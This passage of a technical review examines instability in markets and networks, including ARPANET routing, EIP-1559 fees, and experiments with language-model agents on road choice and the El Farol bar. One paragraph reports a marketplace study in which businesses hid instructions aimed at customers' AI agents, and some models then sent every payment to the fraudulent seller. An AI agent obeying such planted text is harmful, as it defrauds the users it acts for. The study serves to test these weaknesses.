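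In extensive simulations, forecasting from a weighted average of past demand never stabilised a market from every starting point once the ratio was above 1.05, although some averages did so up to a ratio of about 3 if the price started close to equilibrium. The model omits congested power lines, limits on generators and sudden changes in supply. Responsive demand might be worth some extra volatility if wind or solar output varies enough, but Roozbehani and colleagues leave that trade-off to future work.

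### Market makers with late confirmations

Trading programs can also overshoot, because they lack accurate information about their own holdings. *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (Clack, Court and Zaparanuks, 2020; paper dated 2014) models high-frequency market makers, programs that continually offer to buy and sell an asset and earn the difference between the two prices. Each program limits its inventory because the asset's value may fall.

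Suppose the limits are 100 units above and below zero. Within them, the program offers to buy at most 99 minus its current inventory, so its holdings cannot exceed 99 even if others accept the whole offer. If the inventory still reaches 100 or more, the program stops making offers and immediately sells 100 units at whatever price it can get. The same rules apply in reverse to negative inventories. Clack and colleagues proved that without delays, a program that starts within its limits never reaches them.

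A delay in the exchange's confirmations breaks this guarantee. Suppose a program with no inventory offers to buy 99 units and a large seller accepts. The confirmation is late, so the program still records an inventory of zero and offers to buy another 99. When both confirmations arrive, it records 198 units and starts selling.

Suppose a second market maker holds −98 units, meaning it has sold 98 more than it bought. The large seller leaves, and only the two market-making programs remain. They send orders at even time steps, the exchange matches the orders one step later, and confirmations take two steps longer than the programs expect. The table shows a full cycle, with program 1's inventory listed before program 2's.

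| Time | Recorded inventories | Orders | Actual inventories after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98 and 198 | 1 offers to buy 197, 2 sells 100 | 2 and 98 |
| 2 | −98 and 198 | the same again | 102 and −2 |
| 4 | 2 and 98 | both offer to buy, neither sells | 102 and −2 |
| 6 | 102 and −2 | 1 sells 100, 2 offers to buy 101 | 2 and 98 |
| 8 | 102 and −2 | the same again | −98 and 198 |
| 10 | 2 and 98 | both offer to buy, neither sells | −98 and 198 |
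| 12 | −98 and 198 | as at time 0 | 2 and 98 |

The first sale at time 0 already brings both programs within their limits. The second happens only because neither has received confirmation of the first, and it pushes program 1 over its limit. The programs then switch roles. They trade 400 units in every cycle and end with the positions they started with, although a market maker normally loses money on each forced sale. Other traders see heavy trading in a market that has little capacity to absorb orders.

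A forced sale can also move the price, because it uses up the highest bids and continues at lower ones. Clack and colleagues simulated five market makers that had different limits and different rules for setting prices and order sizes, and that received confirmations one step late. In one run the price rose by about 50% in 500 steps, which they equate with about a tenth of a second, and in another it fell by about 40%. Since the five programs differed, the instability does not depend on identical programs acting in unison.

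The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the time between orders, as in the PARC model. The Eurex exchange normally processes an order in 0.2 to 0.35 milliseconds, but processing can take ten times as long in ordinary business and occasionally 200 times as long. These delays would affect a program that sends several orders before the first is processed, but a person trading once an hour would never notice them.

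The simulations began after a program had already exceeded its limit and other traders had left. Clack and colleagues consider such loops dangerous in a market that is already failing. They do not expect the loops to cause major instability in normal trading, when many different strategies are active and trades outside the loop outnumber those inside it. Their model roughly reproduced three minutes of the 2010 flash crash. They had to estimate many of its inputs, however, so the match is weak evidence that late confirmations played a part.

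### Links between stable markets

A group of markets can also be unstable without any delay. In *The Instability of Markets*, Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir (1995) considered n markets that are each stable alone. When a price leaves its equilibrium, its own market pushes it back at a rate D. Traders link the markets, for instance by buying one good when another becomes expensive, or by trading derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices. Each link makes one price affect another, and these effects form a matrix with a row and a column for each price.

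The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is the growth rate of the disturbance that grows fastest. The system returns to equilibrium if this number is negative. It is easy to calculate when every link has the same positive strength μ (mu). Suppose that all prices are x above equilibrium. Each price falls at the rate Dx because of its own market and rises at the rate μx because of each of the n − 1 others. The disturbance therefore grows at the rate

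E = μ(n − 1) − D

With D = 3 and μ = 0.1, the two forces balance at 31 markets. With 21 markets, disturbances shrink at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and with 41 they grow at the same rate. If the links vary randomly around a positive average μ, the formula still holds approximately for large n.

The result is much weaker if a price rise in one market is as likely to lower prices in other markets as to raise them, because the positive and negative effects partly cancel. For symmetric links, E is then about 2σ√n − D, where σ is the typical size of a link. With D = 3 and σ = 0.1, prices stay stable with up to about 225 markets.

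Grouping the markets also helps keep them stable. Hogg and colleagues arranged them in a tree in which each market has one close partner, two more distant ones, four still more distant ones and so on. The strength of a link is 0.55 between close partners and is multiplied by 0.55 at each further level. The strengths of one market's links add up to 2.55 in a tree of 16 markets and to 3.36 in a tree of 32. With D = 3, the tree becomes unstable when it grows from 16 to 32 markets. If every link had a strength of 0.55, seven markets would be enough to cause instability.

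If the links weaken faster, their total approaches a limit. With a factor of 0.4, the total never exceeds 2, so a tree of any size is stable on average when D = 3. Hogg and colleagues describe all trees with a factor below one half as stable, but this holds only if the limit is below D. With a factor of 0.45, the limit is 4.5, and a tree with D = 3 becomes unstable at 2,048 markets. In another structure, where each market interacts only with its own group and with aggregates such as stock indices, E grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of markets.

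Hogg and colleagues speculate that markets learn through instability. When the old equilibrium fails, traders change the links between markets until the system settles at a new and perhaps more efficient one. They add that regulators lack the information to choose the right links and could make matters worse, so accepting the instability may be the most reasonable course. The model doesn't support this advice, because it describes how prices leave an equilibrium but not how traders then adjust the links, how long that takes or how much it costs.

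Hogg and colleagues chose the random matrix to assume as little as possible about the links between markets, so they treated all matrices with the same average and spread as equally likely. But stability is lost rapidly because the average is positive, which is itself an assumption about markets. They also keep the strength of the links constant as markets are added, although traders with limited funds who follow twice as many markets can put only about half as much into each. If links weakened in proportion to 1/n, their total would stay the same and adding markets would not by itself affect stability.

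Links created by arbitrage cannot destabilise prices. An arbitrageur buys a good where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, which raises the lower price and lowers the higher one by similar amounts. If all prices are equally far from equilibrium, there is no difference to exploit, and each market still corrects itself at the rate D. If some prices are further from equilibrium than others, arbitrage speeds up the correction. A matrix of such links is therefore stable for any number of markets. The instability requires links that spread a price rise to other markets without pulling the first price back, as when traders expect one rise to bring others.

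*Financial instability from local market measures* (Bardoscia, Livan and Marsili, 2012) also studies large random markets, in which participants use different probabilities to calculate prices. Depending on the number of financial instruments and how much these probabilities differ, the market shifts abruptly from a state without risk-free profits to an unstable one with them. A sharp threshold therefore also appears in a quite different model, though this one too relies on random markets.

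### Markets that react to their own history

*Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2012) found that traders who remove every predictable pattern from prices can leave a market calm on most days but cause violent price swings on a few. A later version was published in 2013 as *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets*.

Each agent in the model owns money and shares and follows one fixed random strategy of the kind used in the minority game, which assigns "buy" or "sell" to every possible state of the information. At each step, buyers offer a fixed fraction of their money and sellers the same fraction of their shares. The price is the total money offered divided by the total shares offered.

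Agents never change their strategies, but trading redistributes their wealth. Suppose that the price is normally 1 and that in state X buyers offer 60 units of money for 50 shares. The price is then 1.2, and the buyers pay 60 for shares that are normally worth 50. When state X returns, the buyers have less to spend and the sellers have more to sell, so the price is closer to 1. This is reward-based selection, with wealth in place of the number of users. Patzelt and Pawelzik proved that trading in a large market of this kind reduces predictable price changes on average.

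The outcome depends on where the information comes from. If the state is drawn at random from outside the market, with all states equally likely, the price becomes practically constant once there are more than two speculators per state. With that many strategies, some distribution of wealth balances buying and selling in every state, and trading shifts wealth toward that distribution.

In the other version, the state is the market's own recent history, such as whether the price rose or fell in each of the last nine steps, which gives 512 possible states. Price changes again shrink at first. But a quiet market repeats a few patterns, and wealth adjusts only to those patterns. Eventually a small overshoot or a chance fluctuation produces a pattern that has not occurred for a long time. Buying and selling are not balanced for that pattern, so the price jumps, which leads to more unfamiliar patterns.

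The simulations support this explanation. The longer a state had been absent, the larger the price change when it recurred. Patzelt and Pawelzik found the same relation when they went back to outside information but made some states much rarer than others. Unfamiliar states therefore produce the jumps, and the market's own history explains why such states keep arising. Across the settings they tried, the markets that had reduced average price changes the most had the most extreme jumps relative to their usual movements.

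Herding in the minority game makes average fluctuations larger, but in Patzelt and Pawelzik's model the average falls while rare events become more extreme. With 1,024 speculators and 512 states, the distribution of price changes and the clustering of volatile periods were close to those of the Dow Jones index since 1900, if one step stands for one day. This agreement is not enough to establish the cause, since Youssefmir and Huberman's drifting mix of strategies also produces clustered volatility. Patzelt and Pawelzik acknowledge that testing their model would require identifying the states that precede large price changes in a real market.

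### Speed, diversity and foresight

The models make different assumptions about how fast agents react, how much agents differ from one another and how far ahead they look. The last column shows which assumption produces the instability.

| Model | Speed | Diversity | Foresight | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobweb | everyone acts once a season | one supply curve for all | producers expect the last price | supply is more elastic than demand |
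| Real-time electricity | everyone reacts in each interval | consumers differ, but only total demand counts | the operator expects the last demand | demand is more elastic than supply |
| Market makers | several orders within one delay | limits and rules may differ | programs ignore unconfirmed trades | the delay is unexpected |
| Linked markets | prices react at once | links vary at random | none | links do not weaken as markets are added |
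| Markets reacting to their own history | wealth shifts at every step | many fixed random strategies | none | the market generates its own information |

Foresight helps most where agents act on old information. A market maker would need very little foresight to stay within its limit. If it counted every unconfirmed purchase offer as accepted, its offers could never add up to more than the limit, whatever the delay, though it would often offer less than it safely could. Foresight about a single price would not stabilise linked markets, because the danger there comes from the combined strength of many links, which no trader sees as a whole.

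The effect of diversity also varies between models. It stabilizes the PARC population and, when the information comes from outside, the speculators' market. In the linked markets, a wider spread of positive and negative links makes instability more likely, because some combination of price changes is more likely to reinforce itself. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the stability limit from about 225 markets to about 56.

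## Experiments with software and AI agents

Experiments with running programs show how buyers and sellers respond to prices, at least in one setting, whereas market models have to assume those responses. The PARC group ran such experiments with Spawn, its market for idle computer time. Waldspurger and colleagues describe Spawn as the first working distributed computational economy.

### An auction for idle computers

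In Spawn, people with idle workstations sold computing time to people with large computations to run. In the experiments, these computations were Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many random trials and are easy to split into independent parts. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds. Bidders could not see each other's bids, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, or nothing if there were no other bidders. A program had no reason to bid less than the slice was worth to it, because its bid affected whether it won but not what it paid.

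Each computation received a steady income and divided it among its subtasks, which used the money to bid for more machines. A computation therefore spread to more machines when time on them was cheap and shrank when it was expensive.

In one experiment, three computations with a joint income of $0.06 a second competed for six connected machines. If they spent everything they received, the average price would be $0.01 a second. Between 400 and 1,200 seconds into the run, it was $0.0098, with a standard deviation of 13%. In another run, two computations had settled at a price of $0.0033 when a third joined with twice the income of either, which doubled total income. The third won its first slice 75 seconds later, and within a few auction cycles the price settled at $0.0067, twice its earlier level.

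Prices were less even on larger networks, where each machine exchanged information only with its four neighbours. Well-funded tasks tended to be near one another and bid up prices there. The persistent differences disappeared when computations funded only those of their subtasks that were on the cheapest machines, but imbalances still took longer to even out on larger networks. In simulations of 16 machines, total revenues per machine differed by about 13% of the average after 25 time slices, while with 64 machines they still differed by about 25% after 50 slices.

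Waldspurger and colleagues also found that the price in a single repeated auction never settled. Three bidders received $1, $2 and $3 before each auction and let their unspent money accumulate. The price averaged $6, equal to their joint income, but kept moving between $3 and $8. For example, if the bidders hold $2, $8 and $7, the second wins, pays $7 and keeps $1. After the next payments they hold $3, $3 and $10, so the third bidder wins for only $3. In the next two auctions the price is $5 and then $7. The price falls because a bidder that has just paid for a slice can't push up the price of the next one, not because any information is out of date. Waldspurger and colleagues proposed replacing the auction with a system that divides each machine's time among tasks in proportion to their funding, which would keep the price steady.

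Spawn was suited only to large tasks because starting a process was slow and a running process could not move to another machine. It also had no protection against forged money and did not restart computations after a machine failed.

The steady average price in the six-machine trial is weak evidence against the instability that theory predicts. Income was fixed, so the average price had to stay near $0.01 in the long run, however the programs behaved, and price swings on different machines could cancel out in the average. Waldspurger and colleagues report fluctuations of only about 2.5% within each auction, but an average can't vary more than its parts, so this figure and the 13% must measure different things. The trial also lasted only 20 time slices, whereas bursts like those in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations can be hundreds of review times apart. The programs' information was probably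 also fresh compared with how often they made decisions. If a task reviews its choice once per 60-second slice, the critical delay in the PARC group's worked example would be 34 seconds, and messages between neighbouring workstations take far less time.

### Price wars among pricing programs

Jeffrey Kephart, one of Spawn's designers, later worked at IBM, where he studied programs that set prices. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) simulated five sellers of the same product. A quarter of buyers looked at one price, a quarter compared two, and half used a "shopbot" that compared all five. Buyers' maximum prices were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the product cost nothing to make.

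One type of seller was shortsighted. It used information about buyers' behavior and every competitor's current price to set the price that would earn the most until another seller changed theirs. Five such sellers undercut one another until the price fell to about 0.02. Then one raised its price to 0.5, the others undercut that, and the cycle began again.

The turning point follows from the buyers' habits. The most expensive seller gets only a fifth of the buyers who look at one price, or 5% of all buyers. Half of them accept a price of 0.5, so the seller earns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 per buyer in the market. The cheapest seller gets the same 5%, two fifths of those who compare two prices, and everyone who uses the shopbot, for a total of 65% of all buyers. At a price p it earns 0.65p(1 − p), which falls to 0.0125 at p = 0.0196. Below that price, a seller earns more by charging 0.5 and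 losing most of its customers. Kephart and colleagues give the same turning point but put the cheapest seller's share at 80%, which is inconsistent with that turning point.

The sellers knew the current prices, so the cycle came from a lack of foresight rather than old information. The shortsighted strategy was also profitable enough to spread. A simpler type of seller kept moving its price in one direction until its profit fell, then reversed. Five of these simple sellers earned 0.0387 each, more than the 0.0337 that five shortsighted sellers each earned. But a single shortsighted seller among four simple ones earned 0.0690, while the others earned 0.0225 each. A simple seller among four shortsighted ones earned only 0.0136. Sellers that chose their strategy by its earnings would therefore all end up in the price war. Reward-based selection calmed Hogg and Huberman's population because the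 strategies that gained from the swings also damped them, but here selection makes the swings worse because the profitable strategy causes them.

Kephart and colleagues tested foresight with Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience which price brings the most profit in the long run, given its competitor's price. Against a single shortsighted seller, the learner undercut gradually until the price reached about 0.2, then dropped straight to 0.037, at which its opponent would return to 0.5. This cut out the least profitable part of the price war and raised the learner's profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089. When two learners that gave weight to future profits competed, the price never fell below 0.44. Small oscillations remained in what they had learned, because each was adapting to an opponent that was also changing.

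Foresight made prices steadier but not better for buyers. The two learners together earned 0.2425, compared with the 0.25 that a monopoly would have earned. This result would count as a failure in a study of algorithmic collusion but a success in a study of price stability, so an experiment needs to report both the level of prices and how much they move.

Buyers can also cause cycles by changing how many prices they compare. When 0.5% of buyers reconsidered this number at each step, one simulated market oscillated with a period of 15 steps. The swings tended to grow when more buyers reconsidered at each step, as one would expect from the PARC model.

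### Copies of one language model on two roads

Since 2025 researchers have run similar experiments with language-model agents. Such an agent is a program that sends a description of a situation to a large language model, a system trained to produce text, and acts on the output. Many of these agents use the same few models, so the agents' errors may not be independent.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a road-choice experiment with 50 agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. In each of 60 rounds, every agent chose one of two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. Each agent knew the rules, which roads it had taken in the past five rounds, and how long those journeys took. Every prompt also asked the agent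 to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied a daily message to all agents and ran each version ten times.

| Daily message | Average distance from an even split | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48 percentage points | 96 minutes |
| yesterday's travel times on both roads | 23 points | 71 minutes |
| name of yesterday's emptier road | 13 points | 64 minutes |
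| the same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 47 points | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the copies behaved almost identically. In one run, 29 agents used the first road and 21 the second. All 29 then left the first road, which was slower, while 19 of the other 21 stayed on the second, so the split became 2 to 48. After that, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. They had no contact with each other and saw no public report, so their shared experience of congestion was enough to synchronise them.

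With the warning, about 96% of agents used the same road day after day. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the busy road needed 95.2 minutes, but would have needed only 26.4 if it alone had switched. Few switched, and the pattern still held in round 100. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although stated reasons do not prove how the model decided. Prediction fails this way when each agent expects the others to react but does not expect them to make the same prediction.

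The frozen crowd and the daily swings lead to equally long journeys. If a share f of agents always picks yesterday's emptier road, the average journey takes 60 + 160(f − ½)² minutes, which is 94 minutes whether f is 96% or 4%. At 96% the crowd changes roads every day, and at 4% it stays on the same road, so measuring only movement would miss the long journeys in the second case.

Better information can steady a population or make it oscillate, depending on how its members use it. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents with a simple learning rule, which usually chose the road they expected to be faster. These agents stayed close to an even split when they knew only their own travel times, but oscillated when they received the times for both roads. Travel times alone reduced the GPT agents' swings. Adding travel times to a message naming the emptier road, however, raised the average journey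 from 64 to 80 minutes, and all five runs oscillated.

The effect also varied between models. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even without the warning, only about a quarter of these agents chose the emptier road, and the warning halved that share. Neither population froze, and journeys lengthened by only 3 to 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned at length before answering, it no longer froze under the warning, and journeys averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of 92. But more reasoning does not reliably prevent freezing, since a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, froze in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, with or without the warning.

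### Mixing messages, people and models

Warning a minority of the agents worked better than warning all of them or none. Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to some of 20 agents and the previous day's travel times to the rest. Journeys averaged 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when fifteen did and 95 when all did. About 70% of agents who saw travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who saw the warning. At those rates, warning 30% of the agents splits them about evenly between the roads. The two groups' errors offset each other, as fixed preferences for different resources do in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations. Ezaki and colleagues found that averaging the two groups' choice rates in this way predicts the best mixture but understates the remaining swings.

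Human groups balanced themselves across the roads without such help. In twelve groups of 20 paid participants who played 40 rounds, journeys averaged 62 minutes whether the groups saw travel times or the warning. Throughout the game, some people consistently took the emptier road and others consistently avoided it. GPT agents given the same message differed from one another little more than they would by chance. Diversity is a plausible explanation for the human result, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The researchers also ran the human and AI groups at different times, and only the people received a bonus for short journeys.

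Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents in the same groups of 20 and gave everyone the warning. The people soon learned to use the road that the agents avoided.

| Agents among 20 players | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

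Ten people could offset ten agents that all chose the same road, but five people could not offset fifteen. With the largest number of agents, the people gained and the agents lost, because the agents did not adapt. If these were commercial agents, their clients would have the longer journeys.

None of these groups combined different language models, which Ezaki and colleagues suggest as a next test. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the mix of models. The agents decided whether to request a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. Mixing models and learning from rewards each increased overload when the resource was scarce, but reduced it almost to zero when the resource was plentiful.

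This result need not conflict with the finding that diversity reduces swings, because overload and swings are different measures. Suppose ten agents each request a resource half the time. If they always act together, a resource with three places is overloaded in 50% of rounds. If they act independently, the number of requests varies less, but it exceeds three in 83% of rounds. With seven places, the figures are 50% and about 5%. Diversity keeps demand closer to its average, which helps prevent overload only if the average is below capacity. Johnson's agents may differ from this simple case.

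### Language models at the El Farol bar

The same difference between swings and steady overuse appears in experiments based on Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents and a bar with one or two places. They used smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent received the number of players, the number of places and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It gained a point for going when there was room or staying home when the bar was overcrowded, and otherwise lost a point.

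With four agents and two places, the bar was overcrowded in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, it would have been overcrowded in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models coordinate worse, but they warn that other settings also differed between the two sets of runs.

The coin toss is a sensible benchmark for safety but not for agents that the researchers told to maximise their own points. If the other three players toss coins, going to the bar wins half the time and staying at home wins one time in eight, so a selfish player would go. Players are indifferent between going and staying only when each goes about 65% of the time, and the bar is then overcrowded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent selfish players would, while the larger ones did worse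 than selfishness alone would explain.

In other runs, Mori and Johnson gave the same personality to three larger models competing for one place in the bar. Cautious agents overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents that expected trends to continue in 81% and optimists in 89%. The agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, so they were not moving in and out together. The optimists overcrowded the bar because each went in about nine rounds out of ten.

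Instructions can create such a shared preference even without a personality. The El Farol prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tells every agent that going is usually the better choice. Agents that can talk to each other may behave differently. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), such agents could form groups around a simulated bar. Mori and Johnson report that attendance among the 20 agents settled slightly above capacity and fluctuated there.

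### Marketplaces and other kinds of failure

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is closer to commerce, with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses, each represented by an agent. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, asked about prices and services, and paid for an offer. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, and the researchers ran each test five times.

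With an ideal search that returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, lengthening the list from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave businesses that answered first a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

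These are failures of choice and bargaining. Each customer's benefit depended on the price and on whether the order met their needs, not on how many others chose the same business, so crowding could not cause oscillations. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static because agents did not learn from earlier purchases. In a repeated market, the preference for first offers could still affect stability because it rewards speed. Kephart and colleagues found a similar incentive among shortsighted sellers, as the seller that changed its prices most often earned the most.

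Bansal and colleagues separately tested fraud by letting businesses claim false awards, invent reviews or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden instructions. Such fraud can occur in a steady market, so this result doesn't bear directly on oscillation.

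*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when agents could see what others had chosen, the options' market shares became less predictable in every model tested, especially in models that did not reason before answering. As with Klein and colleagues' night-clubbers, imitation makes small early differences grow until one option dominates, and agents have no reason to switch back.

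Agents can also exhaust a resource that renews slowly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, an earlier test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve such a resource. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) test whether agents coordinate or play selfishly when they bid for shares of a fixed resource. The price equals total bids divided by capacity, which is close to the rule that Spawn's designers proposed in place of auctions.

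### The missing test of delay

Ezaki and colleagues always reported the previous round, and Mori and Johnson always gave agents the latest attendance. The customers in Magentic Marketplace did not act on a history. None of these three studies varies the delay, so they don't test the main prediction of the PARC equation, that a population becomes unstable when its information passes a critical age. They also don't involve trading an asset, so they can't show whether language-model traders would cause the price jumps and volatile periods of the simulated markets.

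Giving older reports to the agents choosing between the two roads would not fill this gap. They all choose at the same moment each round, so the time between rounds already acts as a delay, as it does for the farmers in the cobweb model. If nearly everyone chose the road that was emptier five rounds ago, the crowd would switch roads less often but would be just as large.

A better test would let agents reconsider at different times, for example a random tenth in each round, and vary the age of the report. In the run without a message, a split of 29 to 21, which is 8 percentage points from even, led to a split of 2 to 48, which is 46 points from even in the other direction. This gives a rough estimate of −6 for the response slope. With that slope and a tenth of agents reviewing per round, the PARC formula gives a critical delay of about three rounds. If agents that saw reports one round old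 settled down and agents that saw reports ten rounds old kept swinging, the result would support the theory. If both groups swung equally, the cause would have to be something other than delay, such as copies of a model making the same choice whenever they read the same words.

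## Oscillation and instability in deployed systems

Operators of a working system can seldom vary the age of its information while keeping everything else the same, but they sometimes change a rule and record what happens. Engineers did this in the 1980s, when routes on a national computer network began to oscillate.

### Routing on the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, sent data in packets from one switching computer, or node, to the next. Each node independently chose which link to use for each packet. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain why these choices oscillated under heavy load and what their employer, BBN Communications, changed in July 1987 to damp the oscillations.

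From May 1979, every node kept a map of the network with the average packet delay on each link, measured over ten seconds, and sent packets along the path with the lowest total delay. When a link's average had changed enough, the node that measured it sent the new value to all the others. Each node also sent an update at least every 50 seconds, even if nothing had changed.

Most delay on a quiet network comes from transmitting the signal and from the distance it travels, so a measurement stays accurate after nodes change their routes. As traffic grows, most of the delay comes from queues, which depend on the routes that all the nodes choose. Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links. If most traffic uses link A, packets queue there and its reported delay rises. The nodes then switch their traffic to link B, which has a long queue by the next measurement.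 Traffic alternates between the links until the load falls, and half the capacity between the regions is unused at any time.

Unlike the agents in the PARC model, the nodes changed routes almost in unison because each one recalculated its routes as soon as an update arrived. Staggering the recalculations would have been difficult because a packet carried only its destination address, so nodes using different routing information might have sent it in circles.

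The ARPANET's original routing method, designed in 1969, also produced oscillating routes, even though neighbouring nodes exchanged information every two thirds of a second. It measured each queue at a single instant, which gave a poor forecast at any traffic level. The 1979 method performed far better, although its information was much older.

Its main weakness was that it responded too strongly to load. A busy link could have 20 times the cost of an idle link of the same speed. On a network with both slow and fast links, the ratio could reach 127, so a path of 127 idle fast links could have the same cost as one busy slow link. There was also no limit on how much a link's cost could change between updates.

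### Weakening the response

Khanna and Zinky kept the routing method and changed only the link cost that each node reported. They measured this cost in hops, where one hop is the cost of an idle link, because a link loses traffic only when its cost makes another path look shorter.

Khanna and Zinky used a simple queueing model in which delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of a link's capacity in use. If a link carries 75% of its capacity when its cost is one hop, packets take four times as long on it as on an idle link, so the old rule would report a cost of four hops. Using the ARPANET's layout and peak traffic from July 1987, they calculated that an average link with this cost would lose more than 90% of its traffic. Less than 8% of its capacity would then be in use, so its cost would fall back to about one hop and the traffic would return.

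The revised cost stays at one hop until the link is half full, then rises in a straight line to three hops at full load. At 75% load it is two hops, which makes an average link lose less than 30% of its traffic, so more than half its capacity stays in use. The cost can change by only a little more than half a hop per update, so it takes two updates to rise from one hop to two. Each new estimate of the load is averaged with earlier ones, which slows the remaining oscillations.

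Since a link's cost never exceeds three hops, traffic diverted from a busy link takes at most two extra links in a network of similar lines. Routes with only slightly longer alternatives leave the link first, and the others stay unless it remains overloaded. The network's layout thus provides the kind of diversity that Wong and colleagues created with different starting preferences.

Ties between paths could undo this benefit, because a tiny change in cost can move all the traffic for which two paths are tied. Khanna and Zinky therefore set the largest permitted increase in a link's cost one unit above the largest permitted decrease, on a scale where an idle link costs 30 units. An oscillating cost then rises by one unit per cycle, so links with the same load end up with slightly different costs. A link that has just come into service starts at its maximum cost and attracts traffic gradually.

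Under the new metric, packets were no longer guaranteed to take the path with the shortest delay when traffic was light. The table compares peak hours before and after the change.

| Measure | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Routing updates per link per second | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Average path (links) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
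| Shortest possible path (links) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13%. This comparison has no control group, and the shortest possible path also became 18% shorter. The metric can't have caused that, because the length depends only on the network's layout and on which nodes communicate, so at least one of these changed between the two dates. If delay had also fallen by 18%, it would have been about 519 milliseconds, and the actual delay was about 35% lower than that. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to steadier routing and better sharing of load. The number of packets lost to congestion also dropped sharply just after the change of metric.

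Most of these figures measure the harm that oscillation causes rather than the oscillation itself. The number of routing updates is more direct evidence, since swinging link costs trigger more updates. Khanna and Zinky report a 19% reduction in updates, but the rates in their table imply 15%. Together with the analysis of the network's response, the data are strong evidence that the old metric caused the instability, but they do not separate the effects of the individual changes.

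### Ethereum's transaction fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of payments and programs that many computers store and check. It groups transactions into blocks, one roughly every 12 seconds, and measures the computing work in each block in units called gas. Until 2021, users bid for space in a block and paid what they bid, so they had to guess how much to offer.

Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, proposed a fee that the network calculates for each block, called the base fee. Ethereum introduced it on 5 August 2021. Users state the most they will pay, and their transactions can enter a block only if this covers the base fee. The network destroys the base fee, so whoever assembles the block receives only an additional tip. If b is the base fee, g the gas that a block uses and T the target, which is half the maximum, the next block's fee is

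b × [1 + (g − T)/8T]

At launch, each block had a target of 15 million gas and a maximum of 30 million. Suppose the base fee is 40 gwei, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency. After a full block, the fee rises by an eighth to 45. If the next block uses 24 million gas, 60% above the target, the fee rises by 7.5% to 48.4. If the block after that is empty, the fee falls by an eighth to 42.3. Six full blocks in a row double the fee, which takes about 80 seconds according to *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022).

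Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ* explains that the rule deliberately turns some fee volatility into block size volatility, so a rush of demand can fill several blocks without a sudden jump in the base fee. Varying block sizes are not a fault in themselves, but the rule can also make them vary when demand is constant.

The fee reflects the previous block, so the correction comes one block late. Whether it overshoots depends on how strongly demand reacts. Suppose the fee is 1% too high and that a 1% rise in the fee reduces demand by e%. The block is then e% below the target, and the rule lowers the fee by e/8%. The error changes from 1% to about (1 − e/8)%, so small errors die out if e is below 16 and grow if it is above 16. Smooth routing has a similar limit, but its agents choose how strongly to react, whereas here the network fixes the adjustment rule and users determine the rest of the response.

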